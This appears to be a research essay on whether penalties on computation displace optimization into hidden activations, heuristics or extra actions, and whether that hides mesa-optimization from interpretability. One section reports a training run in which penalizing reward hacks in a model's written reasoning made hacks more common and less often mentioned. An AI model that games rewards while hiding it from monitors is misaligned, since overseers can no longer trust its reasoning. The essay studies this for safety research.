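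To correct this, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate. With this and a few smaller changes, their new method, MRS.Q, outscored the search-free MR.Q on three of four groups of tasks. The largest difference was on humanoid robots with hands, where MR.Q scored 0.31 and MRS.Q scored 0.58. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks, MR.Q did slightly better, scoring 0.84 against 0.81. The amount of ability that survives without search varies a good deal, even among tasks of the same general kind.

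Some recent methods try to narrow the gap by training the policy to stay close to the planner's choices. Chang and colleagues tested three of them, and MRS.Q scored higher than all three on every group except the Control Suite. They found that the planner's preferred actions change much more during training than the policy's, so a policy that imitates the planner has to learn from choices that keep changing. A policy that imitates a finished program such as Stockfish doesn't have this problem.

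A planner can also depend on the policy it is supposed to improve. Chang and colleagues describe a task with ten possible actions at each step, only one of which avoids a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63 percent chance of finding the right sequence when the sequence is three steps long, but about one chance in 10 million when it is ten steps long. TD-MPC2 partly avoids this problem by taking some of its initial candidates from the learned policy. A penalty that eliminated the planner in such a system would still leave the policy that had made its search practical.

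## Where computation goes when it is restricted

A limit on computation in one part of a system can move the work elsewhere or make the system worse. Showing that the work moved requires evidence that performance held up and that the missing work now happens elsewhere, as extra operations, extra actions or intermediate results inside the network. If performance falls and no such work is found, the system has lost ability. Most of the relevant experiments impose a fixed limit instead of a penalty, so they are better evidence of where computation can go than of where a penalty would move it.

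### Into parallel width

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence of inputs, each of which can change its state. A light switch is an example, with two states and the inputs "toggle" and "do nothing". The obvious way to find its state after 100 inputs is to update it 100 times, but a transformer with eight layers has too few to do that in a single pass.

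*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a network can get the same answer. Each input acts as a rule that assigns a next state to every current state, and any two successive rules combine into one. The network can combine the first rule with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results in pairs. For 100 inputs, this takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton over T inputs with a depth proportional to log T and a width that grows only modestly with the number of states. For a large class of automata, the depth needn't grow with T, although the width can become enormous. For the remaining automata, shortcuts of constant depth and reasonable width don't exist unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

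These shortcuts reduce depth without reducing total computation. For an automaton with five states and 100 inputs, updating the state one input at a time takes 100 lookups. Combining the rules in pairs takes 99 combinations of five lookups each, or 495. The depth falls from 100 to seven, while the total work grows about fivefold. A penalty on depth would therefore favor the shortcut, and a penalty on total operations would favor the step-by-step method.

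Gradient descent can find such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 inputs. They used at most a million training sequences, far too few for the networks to memorize every possible one. For every automaton, at least one network was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. That accuracy is from the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable.

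On familiar kinds of input, then, the serial computation moved into parallel width, but on unfamiliar ones some of the ability disappeared. To find the state of a light switch, a network can count the toggles and check whether the total is odd, but it has to learn which totals are odd from its training data. If each of 100 inputs is a toggle with probability one half, only about one training sequence in 25,000 contains 70 or more toggles. The networks' accuracy fell when toggles became more or less frequent than in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which update the state step by step, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. So did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write down the intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones.

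A search through a maze has to trace candidate routes, and tracing a route means following an automaton, with the position updated after each move. Following an automaton isn't itself a search, since it doesn't compare candidates. For a line of squares with a wall at each end, one version of the construction needs a depth of only two, however long the line or the route. Where such a shortcut exists, a parallel search can be shallower still, so a penalty on depth discourages it even less than the toy maze suggested.

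### Into extra steps in the world

A network that acts repeatedly can also get more computation by taking more actions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an example in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so each move gets nine layers of sequential computation. Its memory carries its internal state from one move to the next.

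The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which the researchers call pacing. A cycle of four moves gives it another 36 layers of computation before it has to push anything. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and finishing a level earns 10 points. A six-move cycle therefore loses 0.6 points. If later rewards count fully, the network makes up that loss on average when the cycle raises its chance of finishing by six percentage points. The real figure is lower, because the network keeps losing points on an unfinished level until time runs out.

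To test whether the cycles give the network more time to compute, Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to stand still while it continued to process the level. Six such steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the cycles that otherwise began in the first five moves. They also let the network solve an extra 4.7 percent of levels, with the largest benefits on levels that need long solutions.

The researchers then examined 13,702 cycles on levels of medium difficulty. Just before the network would have begun a cycle of N moves, they made it stand still for N steps instead. In at least 60 percent of cases, it then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 moves. Standing still was a good but imperfect substitute. The network avoided starting a new cycle during the next N moves in 98.8 percent of cases after a cycle, compared with 82.4 percent after standing still.

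This is good evidence of displacement, because pacing falls when the network gets the same computation another way. It also shows that the time penalty did not remove computation worth more than the penalty. A second network, which had no memory, almost never paced. A cycle would be useless to it, because it would return to the same position with no memory of the cycle and repeat the same choice forever. It was also much worse at Sokoban. Computation can move into extra actions only if something carries the partial results from one action to the next.

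It is less certain what the extra computation does. Taufeeque and colleagues think it is probably a search, and they found a plan represented inside the network, but they couldn't rule out a heuristic that takes several steps to apply. During training, the benefit of thinking time kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the network had learned better heuristics for the medium levels. If so, computation was displaced in two ways at once, into extra moves on hard levels and into learned heuristics on medium ones.

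### Into hidden activations

Researchers can also restrict computation in language models that write out their reasoning. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to write every intermediate step of a calculation, then deleted the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning. They continued training after each deletion until the models had to answer immediately.

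GPT-2 Small, a small language model, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly essentially every time when it wrote about 246 tokens of intermediate steps. After training gradually removed all of those steps, it was still right 99 percent of the time and ran 11 times as fast. A copy trained without written steps from the start never got the answer right. All three versions write the answer one digit at a time, so even without intermediate steps the model makes about 19 passes through its layers.

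Results on grade-school word problems were more mixed. The last column of the table shows how much of the benefit of written steps remained after the steps were removed.

| Model | Written steps, percent correct | Steps gradually removed | Trained without steps | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 35 | 17 | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 | 7% |
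| Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 | 43% |

Phi-3 benefited most from writing but kept almost none of that benefit, even though it is many times larger than either GPT-2 model. Accuracy alone supports only a rough division of these results into displacement and loss, because a model could also keep its accuracy by finding an unrelated method that needs fewer steps.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the missing steps inside a network. They used the same gradual method to train a transformer with only two layers, and it multiplied four-digit numbers with perfect accuracy. In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on a sum of products plus a carry. For 12 × 34, the tens column adds up to 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and the 1 carries to the hundreds.

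The network's first layer combines pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the sequence. When the network writes a digit of the answer, its second layer retrieves information about the relevant products from those positions. Bai and colleagues could also read the sum for each digit, including the carry, from the network's internal state with a linear formula. The same formula worked much less well on a network trained without written steps. The gradually trained network was therefore still computing partial results that it no longer wrote down, which is the most direct evidence of displacement in these experiments.

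The comparison network had the same architecture but got fewer than 1 percent of the products right. It learned the lowest three digits and the highest one, but never the four in the middle. A larger, 12-layer network did no better. Yet Bai and colleagues found that the two-layer network could learn the task without training on written steps if an extra term in the loss rewarded it for tracking the running sum. The original network failed because gradient descent had settled on a solution that ignored some of the digits it needed, not because the network was too small.

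These results bear on the earlier doubt about whether gradient descent could find a stored policy without a search to copy. Under the same restriction, computation moved elsewhere when training removed the written steps gradually, but was almost entirely lost when the steps were absent from the start. Deng and colleagues likewise found that removing 16 tokens per training epoch instead of eight gave worse results. Suddenly introducing a penalty on computation might therefore cause losses that increasing it slowly would avoid.

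### How much work can stay hidden

A model's architecture limits how much serial computation can move out of written reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the longest chain of simple operations a model can perform without passing through text or some other interpretable step. Their measure excludes exponentially large circuits, because a giant lookup table could otherwise make any function shallow.

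In a standard transformer, the chain of sequential operations ends at every written token. The researchers calculated upper bounds on the length of this chain for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. A model 27 times as large has a bound only 2.6 times as high because most of the additional size goes into parallel computation. The larger model can perform at most 11,662 operations in sequence if it has to answer in one token, but up to 11.7 million if it writes 1,000 tokens.

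A task that needs more serial steps than a single forward pass allows can't move into one intact. The model has to find a parallel shortcut, recall a stored answer or fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve planning in Markov decision processes in general. A limit on written reasoning should therefore eliminate some kinds of planning in a standard transformer. But a single pass allows many serial steps, so a model may still do a good deal of simpler planning within one.

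Other architectures relax the limit. A recurrent network can extend its chain of hidden operations each time it processes another token. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, so each step adds another pass through all the layers. With 100 latent steps, a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 could in principle perform more than a million operations in sequence without writing anything.

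Latent reasoning reduces written text more than it reduces computation. A penalty on written tokens would not count 100 latent steps at all, while a penalty on operations would count them about the same as 100 written tokens. Training a model to reason this way without losing ability takes additional work. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes several methods that aim to shorten the output while preserving multi-step reasoning. One, Coconut, trains the model only on its final answers, while another, CODI, trains it to imitate a whole course of reasoning. *SIM-CoT* supervises every latent step and reports that this makes training more stable.

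Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training. It treats text as interpretable only if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material and still uses it as text. They found that this depth has grown slowly in models with public weights and mostly follows the number of layers, but that latent reasoning could greatly increase it. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. Both statements can be true if the model has few loops or fewer distinct layers.

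### Penalizing the length of written reasoning

A length penalty applies the earlier penalty term to written reasoning by subtracting a small amount λ from a model's reward for each token it writes. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 85 percent with 300. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the shorter reasoning gets the higher reward once λ exceeds about 0.00007, even though it is five points less accurate. If further training let the model do the omitted steps internally and recover those five points, the shorter reasoning would get the higher reward at any positive λ, so the penalty favors moving computation out of the written reasoning wherever training can find a way to do it.

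Even an aggressive length penalty doesn't change the opaque depth of a given architecture, as Sheffield and colleagues define it. The model can only do more hidden work with the computation already available between one written token and the next.

Shorter reasoning can also mean that the model has stopped writing steps it never needed. *SIM-CoT* notes that written reasoning often includes such steps, and removing them neither moves computation elsewhere nor reduces the model's ability. If accuracy holds up, the omitted steps may have been redundant, or the model may now do the work internally. The score doesn't show which, so researchers would have to look for the missing intermediate results inside the network, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication. If accuracy falls, at least some of the omitted reasoning was useful and nothing has replaced it. For example, when users lowered DeepSeek's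 effort setting, its reasoning got shorter and its average score fell by nine points. But they changed that setting at run time, and a penalty in training would give the model a chance to adapt.

An experiment by Deng and colleagues on eleven-digit multiplication suggests that a network can absorb only a limited amount of computation, and that restriction beyond that limit destroys ability. GPT-2 Small couldn't internalize all the written steps, and its accuracy fell to zero without them. With only some of the steps removed, it stayed above 70 percent accuracy and ran four times as fast as with full written reasoning. But the researchers removed specific steps on a schedule, whereas a length penalty leaves the choice to the training process, which might drop steps that are easier to do without.

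### What current models can do without writing

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the time horizons of models that have to answer immediately, without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long a person typically takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Earlier research found that time horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, horizons have been doubling about half as fast. At those rates, they would grow about 4-fold in two years, compared with about 16-fold with written reasoning. The comparison is approximate because the tasks differ, but Redwood Research concludes that most gains in ability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

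Forbidding today's models to write would therefore mainly cause a loss, and a larger one than a few years ago. However, draganover reports that the amount models can do without writing rises reliably as the underlying models get better at predicting text, which developers pursue anyway. Some of the tested questions require factual recall, so part of the growth may come from stored knowledge instead of hidden reasoning.

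These tests restrict models only when they answer, so they probably understate what training under a restriction could achieve. GPT-2 Small went from 0 to 99 percent on nine-digit multiplication when the training method changed and the architecture stayed the same. The word problems are a reason not to expect such a large improvement on every task.

### Habit and mental load in people

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between planning, which uses a model of the world, and habit, which *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes as storing the value of each action in a lookup table. Earlier experiments had found that a demanding second task impairs planning. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) found that this impairment disappeared in people who had practiced the main task beforehand. Practice had made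 planning less demanding without turning it into an inflexible habit. This resembles amortization, but the practice came before the restriction, so the load itself didn't cause the change. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load when Pavlovian motivational control affects instrumental learning*, the main effects of load were slower learning and more random choices. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not rely more on instinctive responses to reward and punishment. Stronger learning signals in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, suggest that people under load relied more on slower trial-and-error learning.

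### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google is analogous, though it involved a different kind of penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacks) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of the training of any released model.

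During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

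This penalty applied only to content. The model could write as much as it liked if it didn't discuss shortcuts, so nothing forced it to compute less or to move the computation elsewhere. It may have planned some hacks in its hidden activations, described them in words that the researchers' count missed, or learned to take them by habit without planning. The figures don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they do show that training against a visible sign of unwanted behavior can reduce the sign while the behavior becomes more common. A length penalty could have a similar side effect if discussing a shortcut takes tokens that the shortcut itself doesn't need.

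## Whether displaced optimization is harder to detect

In Google's run, the penalty changed what the model wrote, so its shortcuts became harder to see. A penalty on computation could similarly make optimization inside a network harder to detect if it replaces a search that has identifiable parts with a policy that has no such parts.

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states can follow from each action, a heuristic for deciding what to explore, and a value function for choosing among the plans it finds. Someone inspecting the search network in the toy maze could therefore look for the candidate routes and the test that each route has to pass. If the test checked for a red sign instead of the exit, the error would be in one place, and the inspector might find it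 before anyone moved the signs. A rules network that turns toward red has no such test, and its goal is spread over all the rules that make it turn.

NicholasKees and janus (2022) argue in *Searching for Search* that a search procedure that handles many different problems can't have its goal built in, so a separate part of the network must supply the goal as an input. They expect this even in a network trained toward a single goal, if it breaks problems into subproblems and uses the same procedure for each one. Wentworth's proposal to replace a network's objective depends on the goal being separate from the search procedure.

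Vendrov doubts that safety researchers need a readable mechanism. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he suggests that the real aim of interpretability may be to predict how a system will fail in new situations, and that mechanically simple programs can be very unpredictable. One of his examples is the 3n + 1 procedure, which halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one. It takes ten steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. Vendrov thinks the opaque networks that gradient descent produces may turn out to fail more predictably in new situations.

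The 3n + 1 example shows that a person can understand every step of a program and still have to run it to learn the result. But the procedure doesn't pursue a goal. Someone who knows only that a maze program searches for red signs can't predict its route through a new maze, but can predict where it will probably end up, which usually matters more for safety. Vendrov also gives no example of a large collection of heuristics whose failures are easier to predict.

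### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The recurrent network that paces before difficult moves in Sokoban has no built-in planner and learned the game by trial and error. Earlier work couldn't rule out that it was applying a slow heuristic. Taufeeque and colleagues have since traced much of its method through the weights.

Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. They call 59 of them path channels, because a strong value on a square means a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. Some path channels combine several directions. A row of strong values in a "box right" channel, for example, represents a planned push to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others store later ones, so the network can plan to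 push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

It builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks short path segments that lead away from the boxes and the player, and others that lead back from the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each segment one square at a time. Some kernels work forward from the boxes and others work backward from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than the ones that turn, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
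3. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a path from growing through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the kernels that extended it also carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the path until an alternative at an earlier fork becomes stronger.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on a level where the path from the target ran into a wall. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network kept the dead end and tried to connect its plan through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning 85 percent of the time for the channels that store later moves and 49 percent of the time for the channels that store the next few moves.

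Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer because it generates alternative paths, assigns them values and keeps the strongest. Unlike a textbook search, it plans for each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position.

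Their analysis also found that the network's objective differs from its training reward. Training penalized time, so a short path should be worth more than a long one, but the path channels don't represent length. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path connects first. When the researchers gave it two unfinished paths that were both two squares from the target, it chose one of length 13 over one of length 7. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it is the kind of proxy objective that inspectors hope to find in more dangerous systems.

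The mechanism also explains a failure in new environments. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and it fails on some much larger ones because the values that represent a plan fade with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the size of the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. This is evidence against Vendrov's view, since understanding the mechanism helped people explain and partly correct a failure to generalize.

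To get this far, the researchers relied on their knowledge of Sokoban's rules and standard search algorithms, and on earlier work suggesting that the network plans from both ends. Several popular interpretability methods, including automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, didn't work well on the network. The researchers still couldn't label 21 channels. They attribute the network's choice of plan to heuristics, but they don't know why moving the player by one square sometimes changes that choice. In this network, the search was easier to explain than the heuristics that influence it.

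### Choosing what to look for

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test on a similar Sokoban network. Their agent is "model-free" because nobody gave it an explicit model of how its actions change the world. They count such an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

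The test begins with a guess about the concepts an agent might plan with. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a concept from the network's internal activity. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could do little computation of its own. On a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the middle layer's probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction in which a box could move. A probe given only the square itself, without the network's activity, scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

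A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity to represent a different plan. In levels with a short and a long route, their edits made the agent choose the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 percent for a box's route. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in at most 34 percent. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move, as expected if it was refining them.

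Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions by time, such as "move left in three steps". The probes for this had 10,240 parameters each but did only slightly better than probes given only the board. A researcher who had tested only this idea might have wrongly concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

The Sokoban concepts didn't transfer directly to another game either. In Mini PacMan, where the player eats food and avoids ghosts, Bush and colleagues at first found little sign that a similar agent represented its future path. After some experimentation, they found a representation that covered only the next 16 steps.

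A failed probe is weak evidence that a network has stopped planning. If a penalty on computation changed how the network stored its plans, the old probes could fail while the planning continued.

### Look-ahead and habit in a chess network

Leela's policy network picks a chess move in a single pass, without a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network considers future moves internally, using puzzles with one winning line. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move.

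The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the square where the player's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect from any other square was equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which should obviously matter.

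Jenner and colleagues also located a connection, one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, that passes information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this entry to zero would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. A simple probe identified the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

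These experiments also relied on knowledge of the task. The puzzle collection included the best line of play, and a weaker version of Leela helped the researchers choose the altered boards. They guessed that the network would store information about a move on the squares involved, and they recognized by eye which parts of the network followed the movements of knights, bishops and rooks. They kept only the roughly 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

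Looking ahead along one line of moves isn't a search, because a search compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

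Even a correctly identified look-ahead may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers find the right move but the network outputs a different one. The look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but the final layers increasingly favor cautious play, and 87 percent of the solutions require a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. With the same adjustment on a broader set of 10,000, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

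The training objective doesn't explain the caution, because about 93 percent of the tree search that Leela's network learns to imitate would have gone to the correct move on these puzzles. The researchers think the network learned a habit that is sensible in ordinary games and also applies it in rare positions where the habit fails.

Leela allows a comparison of look-ahead and learned habit within one network. Researchers traced part of the look-ahead to a single connection. They could also weaken the habit, using concepts such as king safety from a handwritten chess program, but they can't say precisely how the network implements the habit. This fits the worry that optimization is harder to find once it has moved into heuristics. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the researchers had spent more effort on methods designed for look-ahead.

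### Planning in language models

A language model has no board on which to locate a plan, but researchers have found internal predictions of later words when models write poetry or solve simple block-stacking problems. Taufeeque and colleagues cite Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, as part of this evidence. They point out that its explanations come from the effects of interventions on particular prompts, so each explanation applies only to its own prompt. Evidence that a model plans a line of verse doesn't establish that it plans when it writes code or carries out a long task. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the Sokoban network, by contrast, comes from the weights, which are the same for every input.

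Plans are also easier to look for in poems and block-stacking tasks because a researcher can guess what they would contain, such as a rhyme or an order of moves. Nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in a general assistant. Taufeeque and colleagues expect a language model's goals to make sense only at a more abstract level than individual words, and they consider it an open question whether today's AI agents optimize a goal internally.

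Language models, like Leela, can have a gap between mechanism and output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites studies in which researchers could read a correct answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it because the prompt contained false examples or the model tended to agree with the user.

None of these networks learned to plan under a penalty that discouraged planning, so they are only indirect evidence about displaced optimization. The small transformer that learned to multiply without written steps is a closer case because it kept a running sum internally, and researchers could still read that sum. They knew which sum to look for because long multiplication is a familiar procedure. A plan that moved from written steps into a network's internal computation might be just as readable in principle, but only to someone who had guessed its contents.

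### What counts as a search

Part of the difficulty is defining optimization. NicholasKees and janus point out that common definitions describe behavior. One such definition is a process that reliably reaches a small set of outcomes from many starting points. This kind of definition is too broad when applied to a network's internal computation. It would include an image classifier, which maps a huge variety of images to one label, though few people would call that a dangerous form of optimization.

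Hubinger and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring an internal search, but researchers disagree about what a search is. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's broad definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of equations without trying candidate solutions. If a penalty caused a network to switch from trial and error to such a direct method, the network would no longer be searching by Vendrov's definition, but it still would be by Wentworth's.

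A search can also work through constraints instead of a list of candidate solutions, as in Wentworth's example of the grocery trip. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a chess player who looks for threats, each of which rules out every plan that ignores it. Someone who inspected the player's thoughts for complete sequences of moves might find none. Experienced players also treat familiar groups of pieces as single units. This makes the search smaller, but it also means the player thinks in a private vocabulary. The more a network compresses its representations, the more they should look like noise to an outsider.

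This matters for penalties because compression can reduce the computation a search needs. The mixed network in the toy maze survived a penalty that eliminated exhaustive search because its rules left only 16 routes to compare. If those rules also described routes in abstract terms, an inspector would have fewer candidates to find and more trouble recognizing them. A moderate penalty might therefore leave mainly the searches that are hardest to detect.

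Probes can also give false positives. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study that trained probes to read concepts such as king safety from AlphaZero. A probe for king safety might instead be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which is closely related. Editing the network's activity is a better test, but it is hard to change one concept without disturbing others.

### Measuring goals from behavior

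Another approach ignores mechanism and measures how well a goal explains what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behavior. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of the expected sum, over all decisions, of [log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)]

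Here π is the system's policy and U is a utility function representing the proposed goal. At each decision, s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes, and n is the number of available actions. The policies π′ are predictions of how something pursuing U would act. For each level of success at U, the set of these policies contains the most random one that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

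The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, while random guessing has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Moving optimization from a search into stored skill can't lower the MEG score if behavior stays the same. In the toy maze, any network that always finds the exit scores 10 bits for the goal of reaching it, whether it searches or looks up its answers. MEG would therefore help test whether a penalty leaves goal-directed behavior intact.

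The goal-directedness score that MacDermott and colleagues propose depends on which utility functions the researcher considers. They extend the measure to cases where the goal is unknown, but they still need a set of possible goals to choose from. A policy that always does the worst possible thing scores as high as one that always does the best, because both are equally predictable. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so it is difficult to compare systems that do different tasks.

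The most serious limit for safety is that MEG measures only the behavior being tested. Suppose a red sign hangs over every exit in a maze. A network that follows the signs scores 10 bits for both "reach the exit" and "reach the red sign". If someone moves the signs to dead ends, the network still scores 10 bits for reaching the sign but almost nothing for reaching the exit. MEG can distinguish the two goals only if someone thinks to run that test. In principle, someone who could inspect a search and find its goal wouldn't need the test.

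### An experiment with matched agents

Researchers could run a direct test by training several groups of agents on the same task, each group with a heavier penalty on computation than the last. In Sokoban, for example, the agents could choose how many times to run their layers before each move and lose a little reward for each run. The researchers would train the heavily penalized agents for longer, until every group solved the same share of unseen levels. Otherwise, a group might look less goal-directed only because it was worse at the game.

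Training would also have to leave the goal ambiguous. For example, every target in training could be red, and later tests could include uncolored targets and red decoys. The researchers would then measure how much extra thinking time helps each group, how well probes and edits work, and how often the agents push boxes onto decoys. The two sides in the debate expect different patterns in these measurements.

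| Interpretation | Benefit of thinking time | Success of probes and edits | Boxes pushed onto decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty moves optimization and hides it | falls | falls | unchanged |
| The penalty moves optimization but leaves it readable | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| The penalty makes the wrong goal less dangerous | falls | may fall or stay the same | falls |
| The penalty leaves the search in place | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

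Fixed probes would bias the second measurement, because the right concepts to probe for can differ between agents, as Bush and colleagues found with Mini PacMan. A fairer comparison would give separate research teams equal time to study each group of agents, without telling them which penalty the group had trained under.

Bush and colleagues did something close to part of this experiment by varying their agents' design. Three of the agents perform nine layers of computation before each move but arrange those layers differently.

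| Agent | Unseen levels solved | Extra medium-difficulty levels solved with thinking time | Where probes could read plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run nine times | 84.9% | 0.8% | its only layer |
| Nine layers, run once | 94.2% | 5.3% | layers 6 to 8 for boxes, 8 and 9 for the player |
| Three layers, run three times | 97.3% | gain on medium and hard levels | all three layers |

The researchers also found readable plans in a network of 24 blocks that has no memory and runs only once per move. Its plan for the boxes became clearer until about the tenth block, and its plan for the player until about the sixteenth. Planning in Sokoban therefore seems to remain detectable across different designs, although its location changes. But these agents faced no penalty on computation and weren't equally good at the game. The last agent in the table had also trained for two and a half times as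 long as the other two.

Comparing the two research teams' main agents comes slightly closer to varying a penalty. Bush and colleagues' agent lost 0.01 points per move, and the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied lost 0.1. Each move gives either network another nine layers of computation, so the lost points act as a mild penalty on total computation. Both agents had readable plans. But the agents also differed in how they saw the board and how long they trained, and neither team trained its agent with an ambiguous goal, so the comparison can't show whether a heavier penalty changes how an agent pursues the wrong goal.
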